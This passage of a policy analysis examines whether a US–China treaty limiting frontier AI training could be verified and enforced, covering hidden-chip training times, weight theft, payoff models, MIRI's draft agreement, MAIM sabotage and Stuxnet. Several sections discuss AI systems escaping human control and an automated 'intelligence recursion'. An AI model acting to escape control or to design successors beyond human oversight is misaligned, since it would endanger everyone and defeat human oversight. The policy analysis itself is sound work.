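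Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed in the 16-bit number format common in training. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need about 289 days for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and a cluster of 10,000 would need nearly eight years. Chips spread over several sites would probably be slower, because they would wait longer for each other's results.

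Better algorithms shorten these times. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that continues, a project that starts later will need fewer operations to match a given model. The table shows how many days each cluster would take to match the result of a 10²⁷-operation run that uses today's methods.

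| Hidden chips | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years | Start in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,894 | 965 | 322 | 107 |
| 100,000 | 289 | 96 | 32 | 11 |
| 660,000 | 44 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

A government with only 10,000 hidden chips would therefore do best to wait. It could finish the run in less than three years by waiting about two years and then running the chips for eleven months, whereas starting now and keeping to today's methods would take almost eight years. The bottom row assumes that China could gather every smuggled chip in the middle estimate without anyone noticing, which is unlikely. But the AI Futures Project's middle estimate of what China could hide under Plan A is even larger, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete the run in about 19 days even with today's methods.

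The same progress also makes a fixed threshold less effective. After a little over two years of threefold annual gains, matching today's 10²⁷-operation model would take fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the treaty's threshold were 10²⁶, the laboratory could then train such a model openly without violating the treaty. To keep up, negotiators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, which would bring more ordinary companies under the rules.

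The threefold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months, so the best finishing time for 10,000 chips would be between two and a little over four years. The gains may also be smaller for small projects. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with computing. A treaty might slow progress further by limiting the large experiments researchers need to discover which methods work.

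A secret project would also have to learn the new methods, either by reading published research or by stealing what laboratories keep secret. In a later report on protecting these secret methods, RAND calls them far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A state that is good at hacking could therefore need fewer hidden chips.

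### Does theft make a treaty more or less attractive?

Theft gives a leader more reason to sign a treaty and a follower less. Suppose a leader spends 60 to develop a new model, and for each month that only the leader has it, the leader gains 10 and the follower loses 10. If the follower needs a year to catch up, the leader comes out ahead by 120 − 60 = 60. If the follower steals the model after three months, the leader gains only 30 and ends up 30 worse off than if it had not developed the model. The theft also cuts the follower's loss from 120 to 30, so the follower has less to gain from a treaty. A leader that expects to keep a model to itself for less than six months would do better to accept a limit.

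A treaty that stopped the leader would save the follower 120 if the follower could not steal models, but only 30 if it could. The follower would also lose the chance to steal a model that somebody else had paid for. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the leader's alternatives to signing, such as improving its security or working faster so that any stolen model would soon be out of date.

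The United States sped up its nuclear weapons work after the Soviet Union stole the design of the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. In 1946 the Soviet Union opposed an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Having the design may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to refuse, but they also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

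A stolen AI model could save a lagging country more work than the bomb secrets Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists still had to produce plutonium, whereas a stolen model is ready to run, though serving many users takes a lot of chips.

Stopping leaks of models and computing power would change the bargain again. New American restrictions on overseas computing and tighter blocks on distillation have delayed Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

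If these measures keep working, China will have more reason to want an agreement and the United States less. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. Washington could then control frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term.

### Would shared security standards have to come first?

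Security would have to improve somewhat before the reference case or alongside it, because few laboratories would willingly announce a valuable model they could not protect. Requiring SL5 first would delay an agreement for years. Weaker commitments need less security, since a government could give notice of a large training run without saying where or exactly when it would happen.

The two governments could plausibly agree on a common minimum of about SL3. Both would suffer if a criminal gang or terrorist group stole a dangerous model, and RAND has already published the security measures for that level. The United States has helped a rival with security before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for safer storage and transport of Russian nuclear weapons, even though those weapons could still reach American cities. But Russia was short of money at the time and wanted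 the help, and it ended most of the cooperation in 2014 as relations broke down over Ukraine.

States would find it much harder to share protection against each other's spies. If American experts taught Chinese laboratories how to reach SL5, they would lock out their own intelligence agencies, which might be the best hope of discovering a secret training run.

SL5 would also complicate inspections. It requires supervision of everyone who enters, and hardware that comes from the laboratory itself or an extremely reliable supplier, so a sensor made in China could hardly qualify for an American data centre. But strong security would also help inspectors, because if weights could not leave a site, inspectors would know where every copy of a model was running. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor models in use. Engineers would need to design the security and the monitoring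 together, preferably before the next large data centres are built, because adding either to a finished site would be slow and expensive.

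## What could make cheating cost more than it gains?

Cheating on an AI treaty would hurt a government more than it helped if the forbidden system was likely to escape human control, or if other states could stop the project in time and make the attempt expensive. Governments disagree about the danger of losing control, and most penalties work too slowly to stop a training run that lasts weeks. Sabotage could work faster, but it is the penalty most likely to wreck the treaty.

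### When is restraint worth more than winning?

Much of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If building it first gave a country lasting dominance, every country would have reason to break a treaty. But if nobody could control it, it might harm its builder as badly as anyone else.

A calculation with invented values combines the two possibilities. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, an undetected and successful breakout is worth 5, and a catastrophe is worth −10. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, the average value of a breakout is

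5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 5 − 15p

Restraint is better once *p* exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe counted as −50, because it might kill everyone, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with, by coincidence, almost the same tipping point. In each round, a player earns more by developing AI unsafely, whatever the other player does. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two players who both develop safely can expect to earn more than two who both develop unsafely.

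A country's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by racing whatever the other does. The paper's example is a state that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. With the values above, that state would still be tempted to race, since a breakout would be worth 3.5. It would prefer restraint if it valued a catastrophe at below −15, which seems reasonable for a threat to human survival.

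*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. If two governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they worry much less, both race. At levels of worry in between, both might pause if they trusted each other, or the leader might pause while the country behind tries to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive.

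In this model, the two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. This complicates an AI treaty, because many scholars think rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal. The model is simple, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. But they accept that there is currently little room for a pause.

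### Do Washington and Beijing see the same danger?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater. Their model assumes that both governments see the same risks.

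Suppose instead that Washington thinks *p* is 5 percent and Beijing thinks it is 20 percent. A breakout then looks worth 4.25 to Washington and 2 to Beijing, so Beijing would want a treaty but could not count on Washington to keep it. Beijing would also bear the consequences if Washington was wrong, because a system that escaped control could harm both countries, whichever one built it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. They judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. In Shenzhen, Xi stressed human control of AI more than Trump did, but neither quantified the danger.

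These statements are weak evidence of what either government believes, because a country that is behind has reason to call for caution and one that is ahead has reason to play down the risk. Chinese companies have ambitions too. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Expert estimates of the risk cannot settle the matter for the two governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, a range that includes the 13 percent tipping point. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A frightening accident might bring the governments closer together, but Weisiger finds it unclear whether the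 false alarms of the Cold War made leaders much more willing to limit arms.

### What could other states take away?

If the risk of catastrophe does not deter a government, penalties would have to. Take a government that thinks *p* is 5 percent, so that a breakout is worth 4.25 if nobody stops it. Let *q* be the chance that others stop the project before it is finished, and *s* what the government is left with if they do. Cheating is worth less than restraint if

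q × s + (1 − q) × 4.25 < 3

| What the cheat is left with (*s*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 3 (it loses only the forbidden project) | Even certainty is not enough |
| 2 | 56 percent |
| 0 | 29 percent |
| −3 | 17 percent |

A harsh penalty can make up for weak detection, but simply ending the forbidden project does not deter cheating. A government caught cheating would be no worse off than if it had complied, so it would have no reason not to try.

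The simplest response to a breach is to do the same thing. This works when the cheater's advantage is small or slow to grow, but if an American laboratory started a 90-day training run only after a Chinese laboratory had finished its own, it would be three months behind. Matching the breach also increases the danger. If each run had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two runs would have a 19 percent chance of causing at least one. A rival would also know that a government that signed the treaty because it feared losing control of AI might not want to match the breach.

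Cutting off a country's chips or trade usually takes months or years to hurt it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten, and an embargo would not stop Chinese data centres from using the chips they already have. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then later suspended some restrictions as part of a trade truce. Embargoes would work better against a secret data centre that takes two years to build than against a training run on existing chips.

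The parties could also suspend benefits the treaty provides. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections followed by a loss of access to each other's markets. These threats are believable because carrying them out does the enforcing state fairly little harm. They suit minor breaches, such as a late declaration, but a government that expects to gain lasting dominance would probably accept the loss.

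### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the full text of a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. They therefore want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and set very low limits.

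| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

Grok 4 used about 500 times the draft's limit on training compute. A run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an agreed list. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. They would then update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

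The drafters chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. Low limits also give earlier warning. At a third of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours but would need about three months to reach Grok 4's total. Inspectors who noticed the breach immediately would have almost all of those three months to respond. If the limit were 10²⁶, the same chips could run legally for the first 18 days.

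If a country suspected a secret site, an executive council could order a challenge inspection there. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such visits a year. If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the offending country give up chips or call for sanctions.

The weakness is that the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Each could block an inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty, so the ordinary penalties would work mainly against other states.

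The two powers would have to restrain each other through what the draft calls "Protective Actions". A country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could, as a last resort, act alone to sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. That promise is hard to believe, because an American president could hardly accept a Chinese missile strike on Texas because a treaty allowed it.

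The drafters acknowledge that no government is ready to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures and adding limits in stages.

### How would mutual assured AI malfunction work?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

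The argument starts from rivals' fear that a country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that could disable everyone else's nuclear forces, or lose control of the system and endanger the whole world. Other governments would not stake their survival on its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that this fear could tempt them into a preventive conflict with the United States even while the possibility of such dominance remained deeply uncertain.

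Large AI projects are also easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, points to data centres that are too big and hot to hide easily underground, weak security at most laboratories and a fragile chip supply chain. A country that bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished, which gives it less reason to start.

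A rival would escalate in steps, perhaps from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Each step would give the targeted country a chance to back down. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a breakout.

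Under MAIM, a rival acts before the dangerous system exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage could work even if nobody could prove who had carried it out.

### What did Stuxnet do to Iran's centrifuges?

Stuxnet is the best-known test of whether a cyberattack can stop a strategic project. The program changed how fast the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spun, while showing the operators normal readings. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit.

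The plant recovered quickly. UN inspectors counted about 8,700 installed centrifuges in November 2009 and about 8,400 a year later, when more of them were enriching uranium. Iran might have expanded faster without the attack. American officials told the New York Times that it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this.

If an attack disabled 11 percent of a cluster of 100,000 chips and the rest kept working, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. A good attack might cause a longer delay, because the chips in a training run work in step and a fault in a few can hold up the others. But engineers regularly save snapshots of a model, so they can replace broken parts and restart from the last good copy. MIRI also notes that engineers watch a model's performance closely during training, which makes it hard to corrupt the model without anyone noticing.

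The Stuxnet sabotage delayed Iran's enrichment program somewhat but did not persuade Iran to give it up. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, after years of sanctions. The dispute was still unsettled in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Critics of MAIM doubt that governments could agree on what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast a missile launch, which is unmistakable, with AI progress, which comes in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a clear enough trigger and that vague threats can deter too. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke one.

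The critics' argument is stronger. No single event marks the point at which AI takes over a laboratory's research, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. A laboratory could hand over the remaining work gradually, so no particular day would seem to justify an attack.

Rivals would also have to detect when a state crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Inspections would help, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see without inspections.

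Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a deeper objection. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. This is the top row of the table of penalties, where even certain detection does not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that continued would also have to pay for expensive defences and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. MIRI grants that cautious leaders might not risk a huge investment that they expected to lose, but thinks a country that hoped for world dominance would accept delays. To deter such a country, rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous.

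Wildeford and Delaney worry that sabotage could lead to war. They cite the 2018 American nuclear strategy, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway and that MAIM would make it more orderly. They are right that MAIM is not the only source of the danger, but this does not show that threats would reduce it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

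Developers could also spread their chips across many sites, bury them or defend them better. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take a long time and slow the project down. That delay may be enough for a while, but sabotage can be a poor deterrent even when it partly works. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, though more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

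MAIM also conflicts with protection against theft. Measures that stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights would also make the model's training harder to sabotage. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to deter both theft and sabotage, with a short public warning to attackers and a detailed secret plan for responding. If Washington followed their advice, it would be threatening to punish the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

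### Can hacking enforce a treaty without destroying it?

To stop a training run at short notice, hackers would probably have to be inside the data centre's network before the run started. If the hackers were Chinese, American officials would probably see them as they see Volt Typhoon, even if Beijing meant to act only against a forbidden run.

Sabotage also differs from spying because it can hurt a country that has kept its word. A government might misread the evidence and destroy a legal project, or it might use the treaty as an excuse to slow down a competitor. Suppose a country that complies still has a 20 percent chance of suffering a wrongful attack, which would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1. Restraint is then worth only 2.6, and the country would prefer it to a breakout only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 16 percent, up from 13.

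MIRI's draft lists cyber capabilities among the national technical means it allows, which the arms treaties of the 1970s did not. But it keeps those treaties' requirement that such means respect international law, so it would not settle the argument over hacking.

A treaty could survive some hacking if the parties did not sabotage declared sites that were open to inspectors. Sabotage would then remain a threat against secret sites and against countries that refused an inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope that deterrence will begin with each country's own spies and hackers and develop into shared verification. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the strategist Michael Mazarr favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of sabotage. His approach would damage trust less but offer less protection against a government that has already decided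 to break out.

### Would a response come before the model was finished?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to notice and respond. MIRI thinks it could plausibly happen too quickly for that. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither view has been tested.

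Training times are easier to estimate, and they suggest that a country could finish training a large model before inspectors arrived. A site with 1.5 million H100s could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about six days. Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors after the council ordered a visit.

After that, destroying the data centre might achieve nothing, because the weights of a large model fit on a few storage drives and staff could already have sent copies elsewhere. Other states could still try to deny the country the chips it needed to run the model for many users, but they could not make it give up the weights.

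The parties would therefore have to agree on the first response in advance. The most practical one is a pause. If the monitoring equipment at a declared site detected a possible breach, the operator would have to stop the run while inspectors investigated. MIRI's draft gives its technical body the power to pause approved runs that show worrying signs. A mistaken pause would delay a company by a few days, so governments could order one on much weaker evidence than they would need for sanctions or an attack. But a pause would work only where monitors were already in place, and a government determined to break out could ignore the order.

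Governments could also slow a breakout by dismantling their AI chips and the factories that make them. The drafters estimate that a country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling because it would also take away the AI systems that people already use safely. With the chips still in place, a country that decided to cheat would need only days or months.
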